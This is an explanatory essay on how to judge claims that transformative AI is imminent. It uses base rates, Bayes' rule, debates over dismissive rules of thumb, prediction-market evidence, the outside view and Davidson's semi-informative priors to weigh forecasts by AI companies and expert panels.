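# Judging claims that transformative AI is near: rules of thumb, base rates, track records and expert credibility

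## Rare events, base rates and claims about imminent AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would affect society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some people who build AI expect it within a few years, while many forecasters think it is decades away. Claims that it is near are hard to judge for the same reason as claims that a war or a pandemic is near. Events this large are rare, and most predictions that one is coming are wrong, but occasionally one is right. Researchers have written extensively about how to judge such predictions, and much of that work is older than modern AI.

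Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made a fairly concrete forecast in March 2025, when it sent the White House recommendations for a national AI plan. On its website, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It defined these as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can use every interface available to a person doing digital work. In the document sent to the White House, Anthropic (2025) added that such systems would work through complex tasks on their own for hours, days or weeks, and would control laboratory equipment. As of December 2026, the forecast period has begun.

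Both the record of past claims and the current evidence matter when judging a claim that transformative AI is near. An easy response is to consider only the record and dismiss the claim unread, because earlier machines announced as world-changing did not change the world. Another is to set the record aside, because those failures involved other people and other machines, and look only at what current models can do and how fast they are improving.

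The dismissive answer relies on a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen, estimated before considering the details of the present case. The estimate depends on which past cases are counted, and people can reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic's forecast belongs with company announcements or with new general-purpose technologies. "Ignore all such claims" is a rule of thumb, or heuristic, which is a simple rule for judging quickly that ignores most of the available information. A person who follows it will almost never raise a false alarm (a warning with no event), but will have a miss (an event with no warning) every time a claim is true.

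### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a base rate with evidence about the case at hand. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999, one true case for every 999 false ones. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

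Suppose that one claim in 1,000 is true, and that some sign, such as a working demonstration, accompanies 90% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 5, or 18. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by 18 gives odds of 18 to 999. A claim with this sign therefore has an 18 in 1,017 chance of being true, about 1.8%, so it is still very probably false.

Many people find the result hard to believe until they count cases. Among 100,000 claims, 100 are true, and 90 of those carry the sign. The other 99,900 are false, and 5% of them, or 4,995, carry it too. So only 90 of the 5,085 claims with the sign are true. The sign raises the probability that a claim is true about eighteenfold, but only from 0.1% to about 1.8%.

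The answer depends heavily on how low the base rate is. With the same sign, a base rate of 1 in 100 gives about 15%, and a base rate of 1 in 10 gives 67%. Two people who start with different base rates can therefore agree on every fact about a demonstration and still disagree about whether to believe the claim. More evidence can bring them closer to agreement. A second sign of the same strength raises the 1.8% to 24%, and a third raises it to 85%. This works only if the signs are independent, meaning that among true claims, having one sign doesn't make the next more likely, and the same holds among false claims. Ten newspapers that repeat one press release count as one sign.

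Evidence with a likelihood ratio close to 1 should hardly change anyone's mind. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Axios (2026) to "take our word for it" that much more capable models were coming soon. He would say this if it were true, but as the head of a company that sells AI, he might well say it even if the next models were only slightly better. The remark alone is therefore probably weak evidence that much more capable models are coming soon.

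Counting correct verdicts is a poor way to compare judges. Across the same 100,000 claims, a person who believes every claim with the sign raises 4,995 false alarms and misses 10 true claims, so they are right 95% of the time. A person who dismisses every claim raises no false alarms and is right 99.9% of the time, but misses all 100 true claims. Which person is the better guide depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and Bayes' rule doesn't account for that.

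A third person could decline to give verdicts and say "1.8%" each time the sign appears. This person should be calibrated, meaning that about two in a hundred of the claims they give a 2% probability come true. It takes a couple of hundred resolved forecasts to distinguish someone whose 2% is accurate from someone who should have said 0.2%, and there aren't that many cases of transformative AI arriving to check against. The nearest substitute is a good record on other questions. Researchers selected superforecasters for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Whether their skill carries over to an event without precedent is an open question.

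### Four kinds of claim

A claim about AI has to be definite before anyone can apply a base rate or a likelihood ratio to it. Someone who says that AI is about to change everything may mean that a system will have a certain capability, that it will have it by a certain date, that people and firms will use it widely, or that it will greatly affect the economy or human survival.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND review whose text was mostly drafted by language models and checked by the human authors. It similarly distinguishes between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when it is used in widespread products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast when the capability will exist, and economists usually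 forecast its effects. So a researcher who predicts AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

The gaps between these stages can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. That may be a bad guide to software, which companies can distribute almost instantly. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues note that capable AI systems might also speed up their own deployment. The electricity case shows that a long lag is possible, but it is weak evidence about how long the lag will be for AI.

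Different evidence bears on each kind of claim. A test can settle whether a model does a task, but it provides little evidence about whether hospitals will buy the model. Flat productivity figures are evidence against a large economic effect so far, but hardly any evidence against the capability. Suppose the capability has a 50% chance of arriving by some date, wide use has a 50% chance given the capability, and a large economic effect has a 50% chance given wide use. Multiplying these gives a one in eight chance of all three. Someone who accepts all three after seeing an impressive demonstration has ignored the uncertainty about wide use and economic effect.

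An AI system with dangerous skills in cyberattack or biology could do damage before it is widely adopted, even if only a few people have access to it. A forecast of slow economic change therefore offers little reassurance about safety, and claims about human survival need to be assessed separately.

In practice people mix these kinds of claim. In December 2026 Altman said in a podcast interview that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI advances beyond human control and comprehension. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that he predicted new capabilities (nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold) but left the date open, saying it was hard to have a strong intuition about how quickly such things would come. He also made a much more serious claim, about human safety, when he said that his confidence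 that nothing would go wrong for people if AI completely took over its own improvement was "not super-high". Sanders points out that the singularity has no agreed threshold that anyone could measure. In July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) had reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Altman said the moment had arrived. Nobody can score a forecast of an event that the forecaster describes as having arrived in July and as still to come in December.

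Anthropic's forecast is better in this respect, because it has a list of abilities and a date. But on its website the company expected that powerful AI "will emerge" by early 2027, while in its submission it wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". If no such system exists by the summer of 2027, the website's forecast will have failed but the submission's will not, because "could emerge as soon as" allows for later dates. A reader who wants to score the forecast has to choose between the two wordings now.

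### How the definition moves the date

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, whereas AGI is defined by its abilities. Forecasters often measure transformative AI by a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a large share of cognitive work. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, but Sarma and colleagues list several rival definitions, including one that requires outperforming top human experts and one that uses a score built from the ten abilities psychologists use to describe human intelligence. AGI could exist for years before it transformed anything, and narrower systems might transform a great deal without anyone agreeing to call them AGI.

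The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", machines that outperform people at every task, was 2047. For "full automation of labor" it was 2116. A machine that is better than people at every task should be able to do every job, so it is hard to justify the whole 69-year gap, and some of it must come from what the words bring to mind. A year earlier, before ChatGPT's launch, the medians were 2060 and 2164. Over a remarkable year for AI, they moved 13 and 48 years closer, both smaller shifts than the 69-year gap between the two questions.

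More recent forecasts vary just as widely. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the median date for AGI in early 2026 was about 2033, under criteria that Sarma and colleagues consider easier to meet than many common definitions. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the Metaculus definition too strict because it includes robotics, where progress lags. The review also considers it too loose, since a model could meet it but be unable to carry out long projects or have new scientific insights, and so be unable to do most remote jobs.

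The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more demanding definition. In spring 2026 the institute asked its regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a system on the market must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. People can easily leave out that condition when they quote the date. After allowing for the 20% chance that it does not happen this century, the year by which the experts thought it more likely than not is later, probably in the late 2050s.

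Definitions may not explain all of the gap between 2033 and 2050, because different people answered the two questions. The survey of researchers is cleaner evidence, since its two medians come from one population at one time. In both cases, a date for AGI is usable only when accompanied by the definition behind it.

### The question in late 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Later that month Altman announced that OpenAI had achieved its goal of developing an AI research intern (Constantin, *'We now have an AI research intern'*, 2026). OpenAI had set the goal and its date a year in advance, and OpenAI itself judged that it had met them. METR, an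 outside evaluator, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

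*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI labs were saying about imminent superintelligence. By spring 2026 the panel's experts and superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, but the experts' median year for AGI was still 2050.

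## Rules of thumb that are almost always right

"Heuristics That Almost Always Work", a 2022 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, uses invented characters to describe people who dismiss every claim and so are right 99.9% of the time. A security guard works in a building that doesn't interest burglars. Every noise he hears is the wind, so he stops getting up to check. Alexander says the owner could replace him with a rock that had "there are no robbers" written on it. A doctor tells all her patients that it's nothing and to take two aspirin. She is almost always right, and misses only two or three fatal illnesses in her whole career. A futurist responds to every technology company's announcement by saying that it will change nothing, and he never falls for a scam.

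Another character is a queen whose island has a volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of her volcanologists study the lava and occasionally report that it looks odd. Others secretly follow the rule that the volcano isn't erupting. The queen punishes false alarms and promotes advisers who sound sure, and after five hundred years only rule-followers remain. When the lava looks strange and the ground shakes, they all reassure her, and the eruption kills everyone.

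Alexander's argument can be put as four premises:

1. A simple rule, such as "this technology won't change everything", is right about 99.9% of the time.
2. Someone who only follows the rule adds no information about the case at hand.
3. Institutions reward people who never raise a false alarm, so rule-followers gradually replace the people who look.
4. Listeners mistake the followers' agreement for independent evidence and become surer than the rule alone would justify.

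If all four are true, a country can pay many experts to watch for a disaster and end up no better prepared for it, but more confident that it won't happen.

### How often the rule is right

In *Rock is Strong* (2022), a case-by-case reply to Alexander's essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the essay's rules of thumb are right 99.9% of the time. One of Alexander's characters, a skeptic who debunks telepathy and Bigfoot, dismisses every proposed Covid drug just as quickly and is wrong about one, fluvoxamine. Mowshowitz points out that with one error she would need a thousand verdicts to reach 99.9%, which would take ten years at two a week. He also thinks her accuracy depends on what she is judging. The rule that perpetual-motion machines don't work never fails, because they are physically impossible. It is physically possible for an existing drug to help against Covid, and he very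 much doubts that she would be right about such drugs even 98% of the time. Transformative AI isn't physically impossible either, so a record of being right about telepathy and perpetual motion is no guide to it.

"Nothing ever changes" is also hard to apply. Mowshowitz asks what odds the futurist would have given on the state of democracy in Hungary, or on cryptocurrency growing as large as it did. Somebody has to decide what counts as a change before the rule gives any answer at all. (He also argues that the futurist would lose a contest in which people had to state probabilities, though that depends on how the contest is scored.)

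A rule's 99.9% accuracy also means little until one knows how often somebody applies it. A former lifeguard who commented on *Rock is Strong* had to check the pool every 15 to 30 seconds, and estimated that the chance of someone drowning at any one check was about 1 in 100,000. At one check every 30 seconds, an eight-hour shift has 960 checks. If "nobody is drowning" were wrong once in a thousand checks, a swimmer would be in trouble about once a shift. Similarly, someone who said every month that transformative AI would not arrive that month would be right 119 times out of 120 even if it arrived at the end of ten years.

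### What a rule-follower adds

The guard ignores every noise, so he is equally likely to stay quiet whether or not there are burglars. His silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it isn't evidence either way.

Mowshowitz replies that detecting burglars is only a small part of the guard's job. Burglars can see that the building has a guard, the insurer is satisfied, and the owner can show that he took precautions. He also defends the doctor, who sees 160,000 people at two patients an hour over forty years. He supposes that she misses three deadly cancers, two of them treatable. Finding those two would have meant testing many healthy people and treating some patients unnecessarily. These are reasonable grounds for employing the guard or the doctor, but not for believing what they say. One reader of Alexander's essay added that burglary may be rare partly because buildings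 have guards. In that case, the rule would become less accurate if the owner replaced the guard with a rock. Volcanoes are different, because watching one doesn't affect whether it erupts.

His other reply does weaken the premise. Unlike a rock, a real guard would get up if he heard smashing glass or a shout of "thief". Suppose half of all burglaries are that loud. The guard's silence is then twice as likely without a burglary as with one, so it raises the probability that there is no burglary from 99.9% to 99.95%. A lazy expert therefore adds some information, but only about exceptions that almost anyone would notice.

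A more general defence of simple rules comes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who has argued for decades that they can beat complex judgement when the future is uncertain. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), he and Henry Brighton explain why by splitting the error of a prediction method into parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the average error a prediction method makes because it is too simple to fit the real pattern. Variance is how much its predictions would change if it had learned from a different sample of past cases. A complex method usually has low bias, but when there are few past cases, it also fits their chance features, so its variance is high. A rule that ignores most of the information can then predict better. This matters for judging claims about transformative AI because very few past technologies have transformed society.

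In 2022 Gigerenzer, Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and colleagues published a test of this on influenza. Google had used search data to estimate how many doctor visits were for flu. A rule that simply repeated the latest official figure had about half the error of Google's estimates. Gigerenzer also often cites work by Lee Green and David Mehr (1997) at a Michigan hospital, where doctors were sending most patients with suspected heart trouble to the coronary care unit. A decision rule with three yes-or-no questions, starting with the electrocardiogram, was better than the doctors at identifying which patients needed the unit.

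Both of these rules use some information about the case. The flu rule responds to an epidemic late, once the official figure rises. Alexander's doctor asks no questions and gives every patient the same answer. Gigerenzer's results are evidence for using very little information, not for using none. Someone judging claims about AI might well do better with three good questions than with an elaborate model, but the rule "ignore all such claims" uses no information about the claims.

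### Who gets promoted

If the queen's volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year, there is a 61% chance that it stays quiet for five hundred years. So the rule-followers will probably have a perfect record over that time, which an honest volcanologist can't match.

A reader of the essay who does research on combining expert forecasts worked out how much the queen should hold false alarms against the honest volcanologists. If eruptions come once in a thousand years, a calibrated forecaster can announce a 10% chance only about once a century. Suppose the volcanologists do this five times in five centuries. Even if 10% is the right probability each time, there is a 59% chance that no eruption follows any of the warnings. If the warnings are worthless, the chance of no eruption in those five years is 99.5%. Five false alarms are therefore only about 1.7 times as likely if the volcanologists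 know nothing, so the queen should trust them slightly less, but dismissing them would be a large overreaction.

Mowshowitz blames the queen more than her advisers, because she asked for warnings but rewarded reassurance, so they reassured her. He suggests that she keep three teams that don't talk to each other and punish the one that stays silent when the other two warn her, or have someone dump strange-smelling material near the volcano and see who reports it. Several of Alexander's readers suggested similar tests, such as hiring people to fake a break-in or pose as patients. Some companies already pay testers to break into their buildings. Such tests make a rare sign common enough to measure who notices it.

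The premise also fails in institutions where a miss harms the expert more than a false alarm does. One reader pointed out that patients sue doctors who miss a cancer. Venture investors lose only their stake when a company fails and can earn it back many times over when one succeeds, so they have good reason to back claims that most people would dismiss. Many people in technology earn a living by announcing revolutions, so people who dismiss claims by rule are more likely to take over a safety inspectorate than an AI company.

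### Agreement that is not evidence

False consensus is the most original part of Alexander's essay, and Bayes' rule shows how large the error can be. A listener starts out 99.9% confident that nothing is coming, which is odds of 999 to 1. Several experts all tell her that nothing is coming, and she becomes 99.999% confident, which is odds of 99,999 to 1. Since her odds rose about a hundredfold, she has treated the experts' assurances as about 100 times more likely if nothing is coming than if something is.

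She would be right to become more confident if the five experts had examined the case independently. If each one's assurance is 2.5 times as likely when nothing is coming, then all five together have a likelihood ratio of 2.5^5, or about 98. But if all five consult the same rule, they give the same assurance whatever is coming, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should stay at 99.9%. By becoming more confident, she has made the danger look about a hundred times smaller than it is.

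In practice she won't know which kind of experts she has, and even a modest suspicion that they are just following the rule limits how confident she can be. Say she thinks there is a 10% chance that the whole panel is doing so. Then there is at least a 10% chance of hearing unanimous reassurance even when the disaster is coming, so the likelihood ratio can't be higher than 10, however many experts she asks. Her confidence that no disaster is coming can reach at most about 99.99%. To justify 99.999%, she has to be at least 99% sure that the panel really looked.

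Sources more often overlap partly than copy each other completely. The reader who worked through the queen's false alarms gave the example of two election models that each put Joe Biden's odds of winning at 4 to 1. Because both models rely mostly on the same polls, combining them should give odds of about 4 to 1, whereas treating them as independent would give 16 to 1.

Mowshowitz accepts the arithmetic but thinks the mistake is the listener's fault. He argues that people who know of a rule this accurate should assume the experts know it too, and should barely change their confidence when the experts repeat it. If an expert volunteered that there is nothing to worry about, Mowshowitz would become slightly less sure of it. A rule that is right 90% of the time worries him more, because experts who copy it could push a listener's confidence well above 90%. He would still become somewhat more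 confident in that case, since the experts' agreement suggests that he is thinking of the right kind of past cases. This is an exception to the ratio of 1, because a listener who is unsure of the base rate can learn it from people who only follow the rule, although she learns nothing from them about whether this case is different.

One way to detect forecasters who follow a fixed rule is to check whether their forecasts change. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters raised their estimates, which people following a fixed rule wouldn't have done. But they read the same benchmark results and news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the size of the panel suggests. The heads of AI companies who agree that powerful AI is near also share much of their evidence, and they have similar commercial reasons for saying so.

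Many readers took the essay to be about black swans, and Alexander added a note saying he meant something slightly different. Nassim Taleb's 2007 book *The Black Swan* defines a black swan as an event with an extreme effect that nothing in past experience pointed to, and that people explain afterwards as though it had been predictable. The queen's volcano doesn't fit, because her advisers know that it erupts about once in a thousand years. Other rules in the essay, such as "hire the applicant from the best college", have ordinary exceptions. Alexander worries that experts who follow a rule make everyone else too sure of it, which can happen even when the exceptions are well known.

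### The opposite rule

Some people say "this time everything changes" about every new product. They are wrong as often as Alexander's futurist is right, about 99.9% of the time, but they provide no more information about any particular product than he does. They would have said the same thing whether or not the product mattered, so the likelihood ratio is again 1.

The two rules do differ for a listener who has no idea of the base rate, because she will learn roughly the right one from the futurist and a wildly wrong one from the enthusiast. The enthusiast benefits from selection. If a thousand people each predict a different upheaval, and each upheaval independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is right. Several of Alexander's readers said the public then tends to celebrate that person as a prophet and forget the other predictions.

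An expert's judgment is more informative when it departs from their habit. If an expert dismisses 99% of false claims and half of true ones, she is only about twice as likely to dismiss a claim when it is false as when it is true. But she is 50 times as likely to endorse a claim when it is true, so a single endorsement raises its probability from 0.1% to nearly 5%. Likewise, if a habitually enthusiastic chief executive admitted that progress had stalled, that would be strong evidence that it had.

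### Betting that nothing will happen

Prediction markets are one way to test the dismissive rule. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens (Yes) or if it doesn't (No), and the price is a rough probability. In April 2026 the artist and programmer Sterling Crispin released "Nothing Ever Happens", a trading program that only buys No. According to Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket*, 73.3% of the resolved markets on Polymarket, a large prediction market, had ended in No.

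That figure alone doesn't make the strategy profitable, because prices already reflect it. A trader who pays 75 cents for contracts that pay a dollar 73.3% of the time loses an average of 1.7 cents on each. Crispin's program therefore buys No only at 65 cents or less. But a low price for No often means that traders have some reason to expect a Yes. According to the headline, Crispin is losing money, but the article gives no record of his returns.

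Protos also describes Polymarket's own "Nothing Ever Happens" bets, which pay out only if none of a list of unlikely events occurs. At least two of these bets lost, one after American military action. Even when each event is unlikely, the chance that at least one happens can be substantial. For ten independent events that each have a 5% chance of happening over a year, it is about 40%.

Large studies of trading records give the rule modest support. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades on Polymarket. Contracts bought for under 10 cents lost 19% of the money spent, while those bought for 90 cents or more earned 0.8%. The loss on cheap contracts is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 47% loss to an 8% gain, and when the researchers gave every event equal weight, these contracts made 4%. In the technology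 category, cheap contracts lost about a fifth. The test is indirect because the researchers sorted contracts by price, and a cheap contract can be a bet that nothing will happen if nearly everyone expects that something will.

Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, come closer to testing the rule itself, using 41.6 million trades on the exchange Kalshi. In markets about a single person or company, such as whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl, the price of Yes was on average 4.5 percentage points higher than the share of markets that ended in Yes, so traders expected too much to happen. In markets on broad quantities such as inflation or stock indices, the gap was 0.2 points.

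A trader who always bet No in the single-name markets, by selling Yes to every willing buyer, would have made $9.91 million before fees. Taking both sides of the trade would have made $4.58 million. But profits from always betting No varied more than three times as much from market to market, and the risk-adjusted return was a third lower. Every market in the worst fifth ended in Yes. Bartlett and O'Hara's explanation is that some of the buyers knew the event was going to happen, and a trader who sells them Yes at 57 cents loses 43 cents. The overpricing of Yes has grown since early 2025, as more people have started trading, and few traders seem willing to take the risk of betting against it.

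Most of these markets are about small events that settle soon, so they are weak evidence about a change that could happen only once. A market also couldn't easily price the worst outcomes, since someone who bets against the end of the world would never have to pay if they lost. The rule already does badly in one serious category, military and defence questions, where longshot bets won 52% of the time according to ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026). In the last twelve hours before those markets closed, more of the longshot bets were on the winning side than on the losing side, which ACDC examines as a possible sign of insider trading.

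## Base rates and the choice of comparison class

A forecaster who starts from a base rate of 1 in 1,000 will usually dismiss the same claims as a futurist who says "it will change nothing" about every new technology. But the forecaster uses Bayes' rule to work out how far new evidence should move that number, while the futurist gives the same answer whatever the evidence. Other people can also check the base rate, because it comes from a list of past cases. Most disagreements about base rates for AI are about which cases belong on the list.

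### The outside view and the inside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a high-school course on judgement and decision-making for Israel's Ministry of Education. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls that after about a year they had an outline and a couple of chapters. He asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to finish the draft, and the guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. Fox, whose own guess had been as hopeful as the others', said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but the ministry never used the book.

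Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the team's first method the inside view, forecasting from the details of the case, such as the plan and the progress so far. A forecaster taking the outside view picks a class of similar past cases and looks at how they turned out. Kahneman thinks the inside view failed partly because the early chapters were the easiest and the team was keenest at the start. The plan also couldn't allow for divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies. Each of these was unlikely, but something of the kind happens in most big projects. Other teams' completion times already include such delays, so a forecaster who uses those times doesn't have to imagine what might go wrong.

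Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke, and argues only that a well-chosen class tells a forecaster roughly what range to expect. He also treats the base rate as a starting point. Someone asked to guess the height of a woman from New York should begin with the city's average, then guess higher on learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argue that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic.

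Planners have turned the outside view into a routine method. Bent Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006) describes its first use in project management, on a tram line in Edinburgh, and compares cost data from 70 years of transport projects. In the simplest version, according to the textbook chapter *The outside view*, the planner predicts that a new project will have the average overrun of similar projects. Planners can do this because cities have finished many tram lines and railways. Nobody has a list of finished transformative AI projects, so a forecaster has to use a base rate from something else.

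### One event, many classes

Every event belongs to many classes, which usually have different rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem ("reference class" is the usual term for a comparison class). If a sixty-year-old man smokes and runs marathons, an insurer would get one chance of death from the statistics for smokers and another from those for marathon runners. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. But narrower classes have fewer members, and a class defined by every fact about the man would contain only him.

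Alan Hájek, another philosopher, argued in 2007 that the problem also affects people who don't define probability as a frequency. On his account, each of the insurer's figures is a conditional probability, such as the chance of death given that a person smokes. All of the figures can be correct at once, but they don't determine which one the insurer should act on.

Choosing a comparison class is easier with many cases. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that people who make many predictions at once can use statistical tools to minimise the reference class problem across all of them, but not to solve it for one individual. A bank with a million borrowers can test whether its groupings work, but someone judging whether transformative AI will arrive by 2030 has only one case and can't test a comparison class this way.

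Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 could go into several comparison classes. It is a company's forecast about its own products, which companies often get roughly right. It is also a prediction that human-level AI is near, and no earlier prediction of that kind has clearly come true. Anthropic and its critics can each choose a class that favors their view without misstating any facts.

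### The argument from past hype

People who dismiss claims about imminent AI often rely on an argument like this one:

1. Earlier claims that human-level AI was imminent failed.
2. The present claim belongs with them.
3. Nothing relevant sets it apart.
4. Therefore it will probably fail too.

The first premise is broadly true, at least of predictions whose dates have passed. The second is a reasonable choice of comparison class. The third needs checking, and Kahneman checked it. The blog post *Major projects* (2013) quotes the version of the story he published with Lovallo, in which Fox could think of no "relevant factor" in the team's favour and thought its resources and potential slightly below average. Fox could answer because he knew the other teams and some of them had finished. A factor is relevant if cases with it turn out differently from cases without it. If every past case failed,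 nobody can learn from the record alone which factors matter, so anyone defending the third premise needs some other knowledge of what held earlier AI back.

A larger problem is that until a one-time event happens, every prediction of it that comes due fails. Suppose that AGI arrives in the 80th year of research, and that every year somebody predicts it within ten years. At the end of year 70, the predictions from the first 60 years have all failed, but the prediction made in year 70 is correct. If AGI were instead going to arrive in year 800, the record at year 70 would be the same. Similarly, all the predictions of imminent powered flight that had come due by 1902 had failed.

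The failure rate of AGI predictions doesn't measure how likely AGI is to arrive in a given year. If twice as many people had predicted human-level AI in the 1960s, there would be twice as many failed predictions today, but AGI would be no further away. The number of years that have passed without AGI is better evidence of that likelihood, because it doesn't depend on how many people made predictions.

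Failed predictions are still evidence about the people who make them. If researchers in a field announce breakthroughs whether or not one is coming, their latest announcement gives a listener no reason to raise or lower her probability of a breakthrough. People who cite past hype often lower theirs anyway. They may still be right that a breakthrough is unlikely, but only if its base rate is low, which has to be estimated separately.

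A fairer class would include predictions about many technologies, whether or not they arrived. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, suggests collecting technological developments that people predicted between about 1850 and 1920, and that seemed crazy at the time, to see what percentage came true. He lists this as future research, and his own report uses the years of failure instead.

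### Seventy years without AGI

Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College started the field of AI. Each year this person learns how much labour and computing power have gone into AI research, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by some later date.

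An old answer is Laplace's rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to whether the sun will rise tomorrow. It assumes that, before any trials, every possible chance of success per trial is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). Sixty-four years of failure, from 1956 to 2020, would give a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

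Davidson rejects this because, with n = 0, the rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary choice of trial length, and rises to 99% if each trial is a month instead of a year.

His remedy is to choose the first-year chance, f, from evidence about other research projects. After n years of failure:

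chance of success next year = 1 / (1/f + n)

With f = 1/2 this is Laplace's rule. A forecaster who uses it has four choices to make:

1. When to start counting failures. Davidson mostly uses 1956.
2. What counts as a trial. The simplest choice is a calendar year.
3. The first-year chance. Davidson prefers a value between 1/1,000 and 1/100, and his central figure is 1/300. This amounts to a 50% chance of success within the first 299 years.
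4. How quickly failures should lower the estimate. Davidson controls this with a number of "virtual successes", v, which replaces n in the formula by n/v. He prefers values from 0.5 to 1, and v = 1 gives the formula above.

To get the chance over several years, the forecaster multiplies the chances of failing in each one. Next year's chance of failure is (1/f + n − 1)/(1/f + n), and the following year's is (1/f + n)/(1/f + n + 1). The top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the one before, which leaves a short formula:

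chance of success within k years = k / (1/f + n + k − 1)

At the end of 2026, n is 70, unless OpenAI has already reached AGI, as its president believes. With f = 1/300, the chance of AGI in the following ten years is 10/(300 + 70 + 9), or 2.6%.

| First-year chance, f | Chance within the first ten years | Chance next year, after 70 failures | Chance within the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 91% | 1.4% | 12% |
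| 1/100 | 9.2% | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure reduce the yearly chance by a factor of 36 for someone who began with a yearly chance of 1/2, but by only a fifth, from 0.33% to 0.27%, for someone who began at 1/300. The estimate that began at 1/300 changes less because it already implied an 81% chance of seventy years of failure, compared with 1.4% for the estimate that began at 1/2.

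By this formula, seventy years of failed attempts don't by themselves justify putting the chance of AGI in the next decade at 1%, though people often cite them as a reason for doubt. The formula gives 1% only for someone who thought, before the research began, that AGI would probably take about a thousand years. That person may have good reasons for the starting estimate, but the failures since 1956 are not one of them. Davidson concludes that the failures alone can't justify a probability much below 5% for the period to 2036.

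A sceptic might start counting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. With f = 1/300, this lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 0.2%. But most of those seven thousand years saw hardly any technological progress. When Davidson weights each year by its economic growth, the chance rises to 2.7%.

### Counting researchers and computing power

Counting trials in calendar years ignores how much research is done each year. Davidson also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He assumes that this total grows by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general, so a year of AI research counts as about two and a half years of ordinary research. This raises his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

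The estimate rises to about 15% under a third definition, a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system so far. This estimate depends on how much companies will spend. When Davidson wrote, the largest system was GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train. His cautious assumption was that the largest training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, and his high assumption was $100 billion. Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million.

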